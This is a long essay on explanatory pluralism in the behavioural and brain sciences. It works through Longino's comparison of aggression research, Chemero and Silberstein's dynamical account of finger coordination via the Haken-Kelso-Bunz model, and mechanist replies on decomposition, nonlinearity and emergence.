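More data will not resolve disagreements about definitions. *Dimensional versus conceptual incommensurability in the social and behavioral sciences* (2024) comments on a proposal to design experiments within a common space of variables. It accepts that such designs can deal with dimensional incommensurability but argues that they leave conceptual incommensurability in place. In these terms, Longino's point about unmeasured causes is mainly dimensional, and her point about definitions is conceptual. If one team counts planned theft as antisocial behaviour and another counts only physical attacks, measuring more causes will not make their results comparable.

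But Kukla points out that this creates a difficulty for Longino's pluralism. If studies of "aggression" don't have a common object, they are studies of related topics that share a name, not rival accounts of one phenomenon. Pluralism then amounts to the mild claim that different questions need different answers. Kukla adds that Longino should be less troubled by how rarely researchers in different approaches cite each other, since combining results about different things could lead to bad science.

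Longino's reply to the sociologist Preda suggests how she might respond. Preda asked why she had left out anthropologists and sociologists, who often study social action (what people do in light of its meaning and of how others will respond) rather than behaviour. He recalled a talk on the physiology of financial traders, whose speaker admitted afterwards that it was hard to tell how much of a rise in blood pressure came from trading and how much from a chocolate muffin. Longino answered that interpreting an action and measuring a behaviour involve different explananda, though there is "still one thing, but viewed differently". That is plausible for a single event, since the boy's blow is one event whether an anthropologist interprets it or a neuroscientist measures his brain activity. It is less plausible for a disposition, which researchers can identify only through the definition they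 have chosen.

Preda also wondered whether institutions cause the divisions. Researchers in different disciplines have their own journals, grants and equipment, which could keep their accounts separate even if nothing in the subject did. Potochnik finds a tension in Longino's wish for more exchange between the approaches, because if they were incommensurable, researchers would have little to say to each other. She suggests the approaches may already be integrated in a looser sense, in that someone who considers each in turn understands behaviour better than someone who knows only one. Potochnik also questions the evidence. Longino doesn't explain how she chose the studies she discusses, and her citation analysis generally relies on the work of one author or team per approach. The citation patterns in such a small sample might reflect an author's fame or a publisher's advertising budget.

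Longino's comparison makes a good case that nobody currently has a complete account of aggression or sexual orientation, and that researchers should not treat their own division of the causes as the only one. It gives weaker support to the claim that the accounts cannot be compared even in principle. The twin studies support Ross's worry about telling real conflicts from mere differences. A low estimate for the shared family environment may contradict a claim about parenting or may concern something else, and one has to examine the measurements to find out which.

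### Which approaches do without mechanisms

Longino objects to the idea that a single account could completely explain a behaviour, not to mechanistic explanation itself. In her reply to Tabery, she says she has no doubt that genetically influenced biochemistry affects the brain and, through it, behaviour, and she accepts that researchers may identify mechanisms. But she denies that any of these mechanisms would be a comprehensive account of the behaviour.

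The approaches she compares differ in how much they depend on mechanisms. Coccaro's experiment belongs to a mechanistic programme, because it was designed to find out which part of the serotonin system is involved. Caspi and Moffitt's model is at best what Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism sketch, since it includes the action of genes and stressors on the nervous system but not the steps, which are still to be discovered. An association between MAOA and violence in a family is not yet a mechanism, though it gives researchers a place to look for one.

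By contrast, Widom's comparison of records is non-mechanistic. It cites childhood abuse as a reason why some adults are more likely than others to become antisocial, but doesn't describe what happens between the abuse and the behaviour. If the result is causal, preventing abuse should reduce the number of antisocial adults, so an interventionist would count the result as an explanation. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement would exclude a model with so little internal detail as an explanation. Quantitative behaviour genetics is also non-mechanistic, but it explains less, because a heritability estimate doesn't identify which genes matter or what would happen if someone changed them.

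Both approaches leave room for a later mechanistic explanation, since researchers may discover how abuse affects a child's developing brain or which genes account for a heritability estimate. Developmental systems theorists make a stronger claim. They deny that anyone can separate the causes, and so reject the decomposition on which many mechanistic explanations depend. But by Longino's own account, nobody yet has a way to test their view against the alternatives.

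## Experiments on coordinated movement: Chemero and Silberstein on dynamical explanation

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, used an experiment on rhythmic movement to argue that a good dynamical model can explain behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it. In experiments of this kind, one person moves two fingers, or two people move one finger each. A single number describes much of the movement, and researchers can use a short equation for that number to make predictions and test them in the laboratory. This makes rhythmic movement an easier subject than those that developmental systems theorists study.

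### Two people, two fingers

The experiment belongs to coordination dynamics, which studies how separate things, such as neurons, limbs or people, come to move or fluctuate together. Chemero and Silberstein cite the two-page workshop paper from 2005 in which Olivier Oullier and his colleagues first described the experiment. Oullier, de Guzman and colleagues (2008) reported it at greater length in *Social coordination dynamics*.

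In the procedure that Oullier and Kelso (2009) describe in *Social Coordination, from the Perspective of Coordination Dynamics*, two people faced each other and each moved an index finger smoothly and continuously at a comfortable speed. They had no metronome and no instructions about how to move in relation to each other. Each trial had three parts of equal length. In one condition, participants began with their eyes closed, opened them at a signal, and closed them again at a second signal. In the other, they began and ended with their eyes open.

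The main measurement was relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. At 0° (in-phase) the fingers reach the top together, and at 180° (antiphase) one is at the top when the other is at the bottom. While their eyes were closed, the participants kept to their own speeds, so the relative phase drifted through every value. For example, if one person makes ten movements in ten seconds and the other makes eleven, the relative phase goes through a full circle every ten seconds. When the participants opened their eyes, the relative phase soon settled near 0°, and when they closed them it began to drift again. The order of the segments did not affect this pattern.

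Chemero and Silberstein say that Oullier's team need not consider the long chain of causes that runs from the light reflected by one person's finger to the other person's retina, nerves and muscles. The explanation only has to posit that the two movements are coupled when, and only when, the participants' eyes are open. In their view, one can model the whole system by attending to a single parameter, whether the participants' eyes are open. They add that this system includes two brains, two bodies and part of the surroundings, so a study of one brain would leave out much of what synchronises.

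An interventionist has no reason to object so far, since opening the eyes is an intervention and synchrony follows it. But Oullier and Kelso's other results suggest that one parameter is not enough. When the participants closed their eyes again, they did not return to their original speeds, and their movement frequencies still overlapped more than before they had seen each other. Oullier and Kelso call this "social memory". The participants moved differently in the first and last segments even though their eyes were closed in both, so whether their eyes are open cannot be all that matters. Oullier and Kelso represent the effect with equations in which the encounter alters each person's own parameters. They say further experiments are needed to find out how it does so.

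Coupling also depends on what the participants see. In a related study, de Guzman and co-workers replaced one partner with a computer-generated hand that moved 10% faster or slower than the participant's own pace. Coupling was strongest when the hand reproduced the recorded movement of a real finger and weakest when it followed a smooth sine wave. Unlike the pairs of people, participants did not synchronise with the hand on every trial. One reason may be that the hand could not adjust to them.

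These findings show that Chemero and Silberstein's version of the explanation is too simple even by dynamical standards. Explaining them doesn't require describing nerves, since a dynamical model can include terms for the history of an encounter and for the kind of motion a person sees.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. *Applications of synergetics in psychology*, a review of synchrony in natural settings, points out that the earlier experiments were rather artificial and practically invited people to synchronise. *Interpersonal synchronization of spontaneously generated body movements* reports a less restrictive test, which compared the speeds of many parts of the body as pairs of people moved spontaneously. Their movements were correlated only when they could see each other. When the partners were close together, the effects ranged from small to large,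 with standardised differences (Cohen's *d*) from 0.36 to 1.33.

### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model

The best-known model in coordination dynamics began with experiments by Scott Kelso in the early 1980s. He asked people to move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, while the pace increased. This movement is antiphase, because one finger bends inwards as the other moves outwards. At a certain speed, the fingers switched involuntarily to an in-phase pattern, a mirror-image movement in which matching muscles contract together. People who began in-phase did not switch, however fast they went.

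Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, described the switch with an equation for the relative phase, φ. They treated φ as the position of a ball that rolls through a landscape of hills and valleys, with so much friction that it stops as soon as the ground is level. The height of the landscape at each value of φ is

*V*(φ) = −*a* cos φ − *b* cos 2φ

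where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. Symmetry narrows the choice of formula. Adding 360° to φ gives the same pattern of movement, and exchanging the two hands turns φ into −φ, so the height has to be a sum of cosines. The first cosine produces a valley at 0°. The second makes another valley possible at 180°.

The ball rolls downhill at a speed that depends on the slope:

dφ/d*t* = −d*V*/dφ = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

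Because sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, the right-hand side equals −sin φ (*a* + 4*b* cos φ). The ball can rest wherever this is zero, which is always true at 0° and 180°. If *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4, there are also two resting points where cos φ = −*a*/(4*b*).

To find out whether a resting point is a valley or a hilltop, one calculates the curvature of the landscape there:

d²*V*/dφ² = *a* cos φ + 4*b* cos 2φ

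At 0° the curvature is *a* + 4*b*, which is always positive, so the in-phase pattern is stable. At 180° the curvature is 4*b* − *a*, which is positive only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4. Below that ratio, the valley at 180° becomes a hilltop and the antiphase pattern becomes unstable.

Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. The curvature at 180° is then 1, so antiphase is stable. The hilltops lie where cos φ = −0.5, at 120° and 240°, and their height is 0.75. The valley floor is at 0.5 for antiphase (180°) and −1.5 for in-phase (0°), so the antiphase valley is only 0.25 deep, compared with 2.25 for the in-phase valley. Fingers that start at 150° will settle into antiphase, and those that start at 100° into in-phase movement.

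When *b* falls to 0.2, which in the model corresponds to moving faster, the curvature at 180° becomes −0.2. The other two resting points disappear, because no angle has a cosine of −1.25, and the only valley left is the one at 0°. Fingers moving in antiphase will leave that pattern at the slightest disturbance and end up in-phase. If the person slows down and *b* returns to 0.5, the antiphase valley reappears, but the ball is already in the deeper valley and stays there. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

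With one more term, the same equation describes two people. Because their comfortable speeds usually differ, researchers add a constant Δω for the difference:

dφ/d*t* = Δω − *a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

While both people's eyes are closed, *a* and *b* are zero and φ drifts at the rate Δω. When they open their eyes, *a* and *b* become positive. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and Δω = 0.5, a pair that starts near 0° will settle at a relative phase of about 10°. If the difference in speed is too great for the coupling, the drift continues. The model also allows two people to settle into antiphase. According to *Challenges for the understanding of the dynamics of social coordination*, participants in the finger experiment settled into one pattern or the other, depending on how they were moving when they opened their eyes.

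### Testing the model

*Movement coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia article, describes the model as probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement. However, some of its successes are not independent evidence for it. As *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* explains, Haken and his co-authors built the model to reproduce features of Kelso's results, including the two stable patterns and the sudden switch at a critical frequency.

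A better test is whether the model has consequences that its authors did not put in. For a small deviation ε from antiphase, the equation for φ reduces to

dε/d*t* = −(4*b* − *a*) ε

As the system nears the switch, 4*b* − *a* shrinks and the fingers recover more slowly from a disturbance. The table shows what happens to a 10° deviation from antiphase when *a* = 1, with time in the model's units.

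| *b* | 4*b* − *a* | Deviation after one unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.7° |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.2° |
| 0.26 | 0.04 | 9.6° |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 12.2° |

Small random disturbances constantly push the fingers out of antiphase, and the fingers stray further when the pull back towards 180° is weaker. If the disturbances stay equally strong, the variance of the relative phase is roughly proportional to 1/(4*b* − *a*), so it should grow about 25-fold as *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The model therefore implies that antiphase movement should become much less regular before the switch, while the average pattern is still antiphase.

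Experiments have confirmed this. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, summarise earlier work in which relative phase fluctuated more during the shift from antiphase to in-phase. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) studied a similar switch, in which people moving between the beats of an external rhythm began to move on the beat. Fluctuations increased systematically before the switch, both in the movements and in electrical recordings of brain activity. Oullier and Kelso report that many studies have also found the slower recovery.

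Comparing the two patterns at the same speeds is a more demanding test of the model than looking for a rise in fluctuations alone, since any movement might get sloppier as it gets faster. The model implies that the two patterns should differ. The curvature at 0° is *a* + 4*b*, which falls only from 3 to 2.04 over the same range, so the variance of in-phase movement should increase by about half.

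The pattern also appears in very different systems. Schmidt, Carello and Turvey asked pairs of people sitting side by side to swing their legs in time with each other, and changed the speed with a metronome. Pairs who began in antiphase switched to in-phase, their coordination became more variable near the switch, and the system showed hysteresis. Oullier and Kelso point out that each person could have been following the metronome, so the switch might have occurred within individuals rather than between them. The finger experiment avoids this problem because it has no metronome. Lagarde and colleagues found similar coordination between horses and their riders on a treadmill.

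### The argument for pluralism

Chemero and Silberstein start from the standard that a model is sufficient as an explanation if it describes the observed phenomena accurately enough and also predicts "what would have happened had circumstances been different". The second condition matters because a list of past results could meet the first. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model seems to meet both. It describes how the fingers moved and implies, for instance, that a person who had started in-phase would not have switched.

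Chemero and Silberstein also think leaving out physical detail can be an advantage. Many physically different systems follow the same dynamical pattern, so one equation can apply to all of them. An account of the muscles in a hand would not carry over to a horse and its rider.

Chemero and Silberstein accept mechanistic explanation alongside dynamical explanation. Some cognitive phenomena may need a reduction to molecules, others a mechanism with several levels, and others a dynamical model. The same system can also have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, which answer different questions about different but related features of the system, at different levels of abstraction. Chemero and Silberstein see no reason in advance of the evidence to call either kind more fundamental. They cite Bechtel, a leading mechanist, for the view that the two kinds support each other, since knowledge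 of the parts helps researchers write better equations and the equations help them find important mechanisms.

In *A neuro-mechanical model for interpersonal coordination*, de Rugy, Salesse and colleagues (2006) asked eight pairs of people to swing hand-held pendulums in coordination. Their model gives each person a neural oscillator that drives a wrist and pendulum, and links the two people through vision. Unlike the equation for relative phase, it can show how the mechanical properties of a person's wrist and pendulum affect the speed the pair adopts. Oullier, a co-author of that study, also led the finger experiment, so he evidently had a use for both kinds of model.

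Pluralism creates a difficulty for Chemero and Silberstein, who sympathise with researchers who deny that the brain works by forming internal representations of its surroundings. Dynamical explanation appeals to these researchers because it includes no parts that their opponents could interpret as representations. But pluralists must also accept mechanistic explanations of the same behaviour, and these nearly always include a part that someone can call a representation. Chemero and Silberstein acknowledge the difficulty and say that, as far as they know, those who deny representations have no other argument that would resolve it.

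Chemero and Silberstein make a larger concession about the record of what they call holistic science, which studies wide systems and abstracts from their details. They write that if they had to pick a winner in 2008, it would probably be "on the reductionist end of the spectrum". But they think it is much too early to decide, and they borrow an argument from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who compared scientists to a medieval army that takes the weakly defended cities and leaves the others unconquered. If reductionists mostly choose problems that suit their methods, their successes are little evidence that those methods would work on the problems they have left alone.

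Lewontin's point weakens the inference from past success, but it does not show that dynamical methods will do better with the harder problems. Finger movements were also a convenient choice because, unlike most human behaviour, they are rhythmic, easy to measure and well described by one variable. Success with fingers is a reason to try similar methods on aggression or depression, but weak evidence that they will work.

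### Redescription or explanation?

Kaplan and Craver wrote their 2011 article partly in reply to Chemero and Silberstein. They accept that the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model describes and predicts finger movements well. They object that it relates one aspect of behaviour, the relative phase, to another, the speed of movement. Neither φ nor the numbers *a* and *b* stand for a part of the nervous system or an activity of such a part, so the model fails the mapping requirement. In their view, it is a precise description of what needs explaining. They also accuse Chemero and Silberstein of "predictivism", the mistake, illustrated by the barometer and the storm, of treating predictive success as explanation.

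The comparison with the barometer is not entirely fair, because speeding up the metronome does make the fingers switch. Russell Meyer defended dynamical explanations on these grounds in *The Non-mechanistic Option* (2020). He argued that the model passes Woodward's interventionist test because it correctly describes how the coordination pattern would change if someone altered the movement frequency. He also argued that mechanists who accept this test for causes inside the nervous system should accept it for causes at the level of behaviour.

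Meyer's reply is convincing about the switch. But Chemero and Silberstein's wording is too loose, because "what would have happened had circumstances been different" could refer to a mere correlation. For example, if the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm. To exclude such cases, they need to say that the different circumstances result from an intervention. With that amendment, their standard is close to Woodward's, and the charge of predictivism no longer applies.

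Kaplan and Craver's objection is stronger if the question is instead why people find these two patterns stable and no others, or why antiphase is the weaker one. The model doesn't help much with this, since its authors chose the second cosine to obtain a valley at 180°. Nor does the landscape explain why *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. The physical details become relevant here. Iwama, Yanagisawa and colleagues, in *Beta rhythmicity in human motor cortex reflects neural population coupling*, asked 62 people to tap in antiphase with the fingers of both hands, beginning at two beats a second and speeding up by half a beat a second whenever they kept the pattern going for long enough. The researchers report that the stability of the tapping depended on rhythms in the motor areas of both hemispheres just before the movement began.

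Coordination between people also depends on which muscles they use. In another study by Oullier's group, one person moved a finger to a metronome that sped up, and a second person coordinated with the first by sight. They held their hands either in the same posture or in opposite ones, one palm up and the other palm down. When the postures were opposite, two people bending their fingers at the same moment moved them in opposite directions. Coordination was most stable when both people used the same muscles at the same time, whichever way their fingers moved. An explanation based only on whether their eyes were open cannot account for this.

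The people who built the dynamical models have gone on to study the brain. In *Traversing Scales*, Jirsa, Kelso and Fuchs try to connect the behavioural model with brain activity during the two-finger task. Oullier and Kelso also describe recordings that Tognoli and colleagues made from the scalps of both partners in the finger experiment. A brain rhythm of about 10 cycles a second was present while the partners moved independently, and it gave way to another in the same frequency range when they coordinated. Wanting a second explanation does not imply that the first one failed, though mechanists may take such work as an admission that the behavioural model was only a first step. Smoking still explains many cancers, even though doctors also want to know which chemicals in the smoke are responsible.

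### Dynamical models that describe mechanisms

In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011), Carlos Zednik questioned the division between the two kinds of explanation, arguing that researchers can use the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe mechanisms. One of his cases concerns an error that infants make. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches someone hide it at place B and still reaches for A. Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled this with an equation for how the sight of the toy, the layout of the task and the memory of earlier reaches affect the baby's plan to reach over time. Zednik takes the terms of such a model to describe the parts and operations of a mechanism, which may extend beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. He thinks the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, however, more closely resembles explanation by laws.

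This is a serious problem for the way Chemero and Silberstein set out the debate. They present dynamical explanation as the alternative for people who answer "no" when asked whether explanation is mechanistic. But the use of differential equations does not settle that question, since the Hodgkin-Huxley model also consists of differential equations. One of their own examples, from Randall Beer, has the form

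d*x*<sub>A</sub>/d*t* = *A*(*x*<sub>A</sub>; *S*(*x*<sub>E</sub>))

d*x*<sub>E</sub>/d*t* = *E*(*x*<sub>E</sub>; *M*(*x*<sub>A</sub>))

Here *x*<sub>A</sub> is the state of an organism and *x*<sub>E</sub> the state of its environment. *S* represents the environment's effect on the organism, and *M* the organism's effect on the environment. Someone who thinks like Zednik would see two components and their interactions. Chemero and Silberstein anticipate this reading and reply that we separate organism and environment only out of convenience and habit, and that the two form one system. Even if they are right, the equations still assign each its own variables, and researchers can change one and observe the other.

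The usual method of coordination dynamics raises the same issue. As Chemero and Silberstein describe it, researchers first find variables and equations for the whole system, then study the individual elements, and finally derive the behaviour of the whole from the way the elements are coupled. Haken and his co-authors followed this method when they derived the equation for φ from two coupled oscillators, one for each hand. These oscillators are parts of the moving system, though not of the nervous system. Whether a dynamical explanation is mechanistic therefore depends partly on what one counts as a component.

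In *Moving Parts* (2015), David Kaplan drew the stronger conclusion that dynamical models are best seen as instances of mechanistic explanation, not as a separate form of explanation that competes with it. He argued that they explain when they describe how the activities in a mechanism unfold over time. A diagram of a clock's gears does not show how fast they turn or whether they will settle into a steady rhythm, but equations can.

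Kaplan's proposal fits de Rugy's pendulum model very well. It is harder to apply to an equation that researchers use to describe coordination between two hands, two people, or a horse and its rider, because these systems contain different mechanisms. He could say that the equation explains nothing until someone connects it with one of these mechanisms, but then it would not explain what the systems have in common.

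Lauren Ross's 2015 article deals with a question of this kind, namely why some nerve cells with quite different sets of ion channels fire in the same way. These cells begin to fire very slowly when a stimulus is just strong enough and then fire faster as it increases. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of these cells all reduce to one simple model, which keeps the shared behaviour and leaves out the differences between the channels. Ross argues that this simple model, together with its derivation from the detailed ones, explains why the cells behave alike. A full account of the channels in any one cell would describe how that cell fires, but would include many details irrelevant to the similarity.

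Ross's argument supports Chemero and Silberstein's claim that abstraction can improve an explanation, but it does not automatically extend to their main example. For nerve cells, mathematicians can start from the detailed models and show why the differences do not matter. Nobody has done this for horses, riders and fingers. The derivation from coupled oscillators partly fills this gap, because it shows that any two systems that behave like those oscillators and have the right coupling will produce the two patterns. Researchers would still have to show that a horse and its rider meet those conditions. Until they do, the equation shows that these systems are alike but only partly explains why.

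### A different pluralism from Longino's

Chemero and Silberstein's pluralism is mainly about forms of explanation, whereas Longino's is about accounts of a behaviour that divide up and measure its causes differently. There is hardly any disagreement of that sort in the research on finger movements. Kelso's group used relative phase to describe both the movements and the brain signals, and the pendulum model concerns the same kind of coordination as the model it complements. The experiments may show that an equation without a mechanism can explain a switch between patterns, but they do not support Longino's claim that incongruent accounts of one behaviour can all be correct.

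Chemero and Silberstein also differ from Longino about where science is heading. They observe that mechanists now pay more attention to context and to organisation over time, and that both kinds of explanation have become broader. This gives them "hope for a unified science of complex systems". Longino expects the approaches she compares to remain partial.

Unlike Longino, Chemero and Silberstein also think that evidence can decide between whole approaches. They want to judge reductionist and holistic science in the long run by their explanatory successes and failures, which assumes that people on both sides can recognise a success. In Mitchell's terms, their pluralism is partly competitive. If reductionists eventually gave better explanations of everything that dynamicists explain, Chemero and Silberstein would have little reason to keep recommending holistic science. But they suggest that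 this cannot happen for some systems, because the parts interact so strongly and nonlinearly that nobody can explain the whole part by part.

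## Theoretical arguments that some systems cannot be explained part by part

Chemero and Silberstein base their doubts about part-by-part explanation on what a mechanistic explanation has to contain and on general facts about how complex systems behave, so their argument does not depend on the case of finger movements. If they are right, some systems have no mechanism of the required kind, and it is a mistake to treat every good dynamical model as a stand-in for a mechanism that someone will describe later.

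### The argument from nonlinearity

In *After the Philosophy of Mind*, Chemero and Silberstein take mechanistic explanation to consist of decomposition and localisation, and ask whether both are always possible. One of their examples is the synchronised electrical activity that spreads across large areas of the brain. If what each area does depends on what the others are doing at that moment, and the effects do not simply add up, there may be no component operations that belong to particular areas. The brain's largest-scale activity interacts with the surroundings at roughly its own scale, so if researchers cannot break that activity down, they may have to count the surroundings as part of the mechanism for cognition, or at least as essential background to it.

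Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue against Kaplan, Craver and Bechtel's claim that biology has no workable alternative to mechanistic explanation. Their first premise is that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation. Their second is that systems neuroscience, which studies how large groups of neurons and brain regions work together, contains explanations that violate both. They conclude that mechanists must either stretch their model to include such explanations or admit that it has counterexamples. The 2012 conference version adds that the explanations violate both conditions on any nontrivial reading of the terms.

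Silberstein and Chemero take their examples from research that treats the brain as a network of regions and connections. According to the philosopher Daniel Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism* (2021), these examples include explanations of cognitive capacities and of schizophrenia and autism, which Silberstein and Chemero class as "connectivity disorders". They hold that these explanations depend mainly on "graphical/network properties" and on the activity that unfolds on the network.

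One such property is small-worldness, which a network has when it combines high clustering with short routes between points. In a ring of 1,000 points, each linked to the five nearest points on either side, the average route between two points is about 50 links long. The ring is highly clustered, since two neighbours of the same point are linked to each other in two cases out of three. If the same number of links connect points at random instead, the average route shrinks to about three links, but the clustering almost disappears. The ring becomes a small-world network if one link in a hundred is redirected to a random point. The clustering hardly changes, but the average route falls to well under half its former length, because the new links act as shortcuts.

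Suppose a patient's brain has lost many of the shortcuts between distant regions. Those regions might then coordinate badly even though each works normally by itself. A researcher looking for a damaged region would find none, and would explain the patient's symptoms by citing a property of the whole network.

Silberstein set out the choice for mechanists more sharply in a sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0* (2021). Their view is false of much of biology if they define mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localisation, but it risks becoming trivial if they drop that definition, because explaining a whole by its components is what distinguished mechanistic explanation from causal or dynamical explanation in general.

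### Two small tests

"Nonlinear" means that the effects of a system's parts do not simply add up. The simplest example is a device that multiplies two inputs:

*y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub>

If a device multiplies its two inputs, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 12. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 12, so if we credit each input with the difference it makes, the credits add up to 24, twice the actual output. If the device added its inputs instead, the credits would be 3 and 4, which add up to the output of 7. So for the multiplying device, it makes no sense to ask how much of the 12 is due to the first input. The same problem arises in dividing a behaviour into genetic and environmental shares when genes and environment interact.

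But the multiplying device is easy to take apart. Anyone who opened it could identify the two input wires and the circuit that multiplies, say what each does, and predict the output for any pair of inputs. Nonlinearity prevents us from saying how much each part contributes to the output, but not from finding the parts and their operations. The nerve impulse is a larger example. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the sodium current is a product of several changing quantities, and the voltage controls the channels whose current changes the voltage. The system is thoroughly nonlinear, yet its ion channels are the mechanists' favourite example.

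The second test is a linear system. Hang two identical pendulums side by side, join them with a weak spring, and let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be their sideways displacements. For small swings,

d²*x*<sub>1</sub>/d*t*² = −ω² *x*<sub>1</sub> − κ(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

d²*x*<sub>2</sub>/d*t*² = −ω² *x*<sub>2</sub> − κ(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

where ω² depends on the pendulums' length and κ on the strength of the spring. Neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains both displacements. Adding and subtracting them gives two equations that are independent of each other. With *s* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *d* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>,

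d²*s*/d*t*² = −ω² *s*

d²*d*/d*t*² = −(ω² + 2κ) *d*

These are the system's two normal modes. In the first the pendulums swing together, and in the second they swing in opposite directions, slightly faster because the spring pulls them back. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model has the same two patterns, though linear pendulums do not switch from one to the other. Every motion of the system is a sum of the two modes. For example, if the pendulums are a metre long and κ is 1 per second squared, the modes have periods of about 2.01 and 1.83 seconds. If someone pulls only the first pendulum aside and lets go, the modes gradually get out of step, and after about ten seconds the first pendulum is almost still and the second is swinging about as widely as the first did at the start.

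The motion of two coupled pendulums decomposes exactly into two modes that don't interact. But each mode involves both pendulums, so it can't be localised in either one. Decomposition can therefore succeed where localisation fails, even in a linear system.

This shows that a sensible division of what a system does need not match its parts, but that is not enough for Silberstein and Chemero's argument. The pendulums also have a second decomposition, which does match their parts. Each pendulum swings under gravity, the spring pulls on both, and the original equations assign these operations to those three objects. One can derive the modes from these equations. To show that a system has no mechanistic explanation, one would have to show that none of its decompositions can be localised, or that the ones that can be do not explain the behaviour.

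### Convection cells and formal causes

Another argument from Silberstein and his co-authors concerns the influence of a whole on its parts. Their example is a layer of fluid heated from below. Fluid near the bottom expands and becomes lighter, so it tends to rise, but its viscosity holds it back and it loses heat to the fluid around it. If the temperature difference between the bottom and the top is small, heat passes upwards from molecule to molecule and the fluid stays still. Above a threshold, about one degree for a layer of water five millimetres deep at room temperature, the fluid starts to circulate in regular rolls called convection cells. Warm fluid rises along one side of each roll and cool fluid sinks along the other. Small disturbances die away and the rolls continue.

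*Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (Burnston, 2022) describes contextual emergence, the view that Silberstein and his co-authors draw from such cases. On this view, the container and the difference in temperature produce a large-scale organisation, which then constrains the individual particles and cancels out their deviations. The view includes a new type of fact that is more than a convenient summary of facts about the particles, but no new laws of physics or break in nature. Its defenders don't count every constraint as emergent. The walls of a container restrict the gas inside it, for example, but the gas does not organise itself into anything that constrains its own molecules.

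Some philosophers call such constraints formal causes. The term comes from Aristotle, who distinguished the form or arrangement that makes a thing what it is from the efficient cause that brings about a change. The burner under the pan would be an efficient cause of the convection, and the shape of the roll would be a formal cause of the path a drop of water takes. On this view, an explanation that describes only pushes and pulls between neighbouring drops leaves out the formal cause.

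The obvious objection is that the roll is already made of those pushes and pulls. A drop near the top moves sideways because the fluid behind it is pushing, and it sinks because it has cooled. The shape of the roll adds no force beyond those from the neighbouring fluid and the walls. It is also impossible to change the roll without changing how its drops move. An experimenter can change the depth of the layer or the heat supply, but these are ordinary causes. Craver and Bechtel argued in 2007 that apparent cases of a whole acting on its parts generally combine familiar causation between things at the same level with the equally familiar relation between a whole and its parts.

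Burnston makes a similar point with Plinko, an American television game in which a ball falls through a lattice of pegs into one of several prize boxes. He imagines a version in which a lever and gears rearrange the pegs into corridors and clearings. Some clearings connect to many others, so a ball that reaches one of them can cross the board quickly. The layout of the whole board determines which routes are possible and likely. But each route is just a series of collisions between the ball and the pegs, and the lever and gears explain how the layout changed.

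The comparison is imperfect because the drops of water make up the roll that guides them, whereas the board exists independently of the ball. Burnston admits that biological systems have two-way influences that his toy lacks, but replies that showing these influences rule out decomposition would take a separate argument. That seems right, and convection does not provide one, since physicists derive the threshold and the rolls from equations for how neighbouring bits of fluid affect each other.

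The idea of a constraint can be useful even if it involves no special kind of causation. Someone who knows that the water has formed rolls can predict roughly where a drop will go without tracking its neighbours, and that gentle stirring will make no lasting difference. In *The Possibility Space Concept in Neuroscience*, Ross, Jirsa and McIntosh analyse explanations of the brain in terms of the states open to it and the constraints that shape that range. Such a description can answer questions whose answers would be hard to see in a list of collisions. It doesn't follow that the shape of the roll has any effect beyond that of the moving water.

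### Parts whose jobs change

Burnston's main reply to the nonlinearity argument is that it applies to too simple an idea of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist holds that one can specify what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and should then explain the whole from these fixed functions. Burnston agrees that atomism fails for complex systems, because what a part does may depend on outside events, the timing of its interactions with other parts, and its place in a network. But researchers can still find out what each part does in a given context. Decomposition then has to start from the context, and the divisions may differ from one context to the next.

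His first example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as processing motion. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth. Their responses predict how far away an animal judges an object to be, and stimulating them electrically can change that judgement. Because almost all the cells respond to both motion and depth, dividing the region into a motion part and a depth part would not give each part a single function. Yet researchers can still say what MT contributes when an animal is judging depth, and how its range of functions differs from that of neighbouring regions.

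The way the cells work together also changes. Burnston describes an experiment by Cohen and Newsome in which monkeys watched moving dots and decided which way most of them were going. In some trials the choice was between up and down, and in others it was between left and right. One cell might respond to movement up and to the left, and another to movement up and to the right. These cells support the same answer in an up-or-down decision but opposite answers in a left-or-right one. The random fluctuations in the activity of such a pair were more closely correlated when the cells supported the same answer, which suggests that the task had changed which cells worked together.

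A memory task for mice provides a stronger case, because the researchers intervened. The mice had to remember one stimulus through a delay, compare it with a second, and lick to the left if the two matched or to the right if they did not. Wu and colleagues tested whether the motor cortex helps make this comparison or only carries out the lick after frontal regions have made it. They briefly disabled different regions at different moments. Disabling a motor region called ALM during the first stimulus or the delay made the mice perform worse, and longer disruptions did more harm. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex impaired performance only during the first stimulus. Disabling ALM did not impair simpler tasks in which a stimulus always called for the same lick. ALM therefore seems to take part in the comparison itself. The correct response to the second stimulus depends on the first, so the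 behaviour is sensitive to context, but the researchers still identified separate contributions from two regions.

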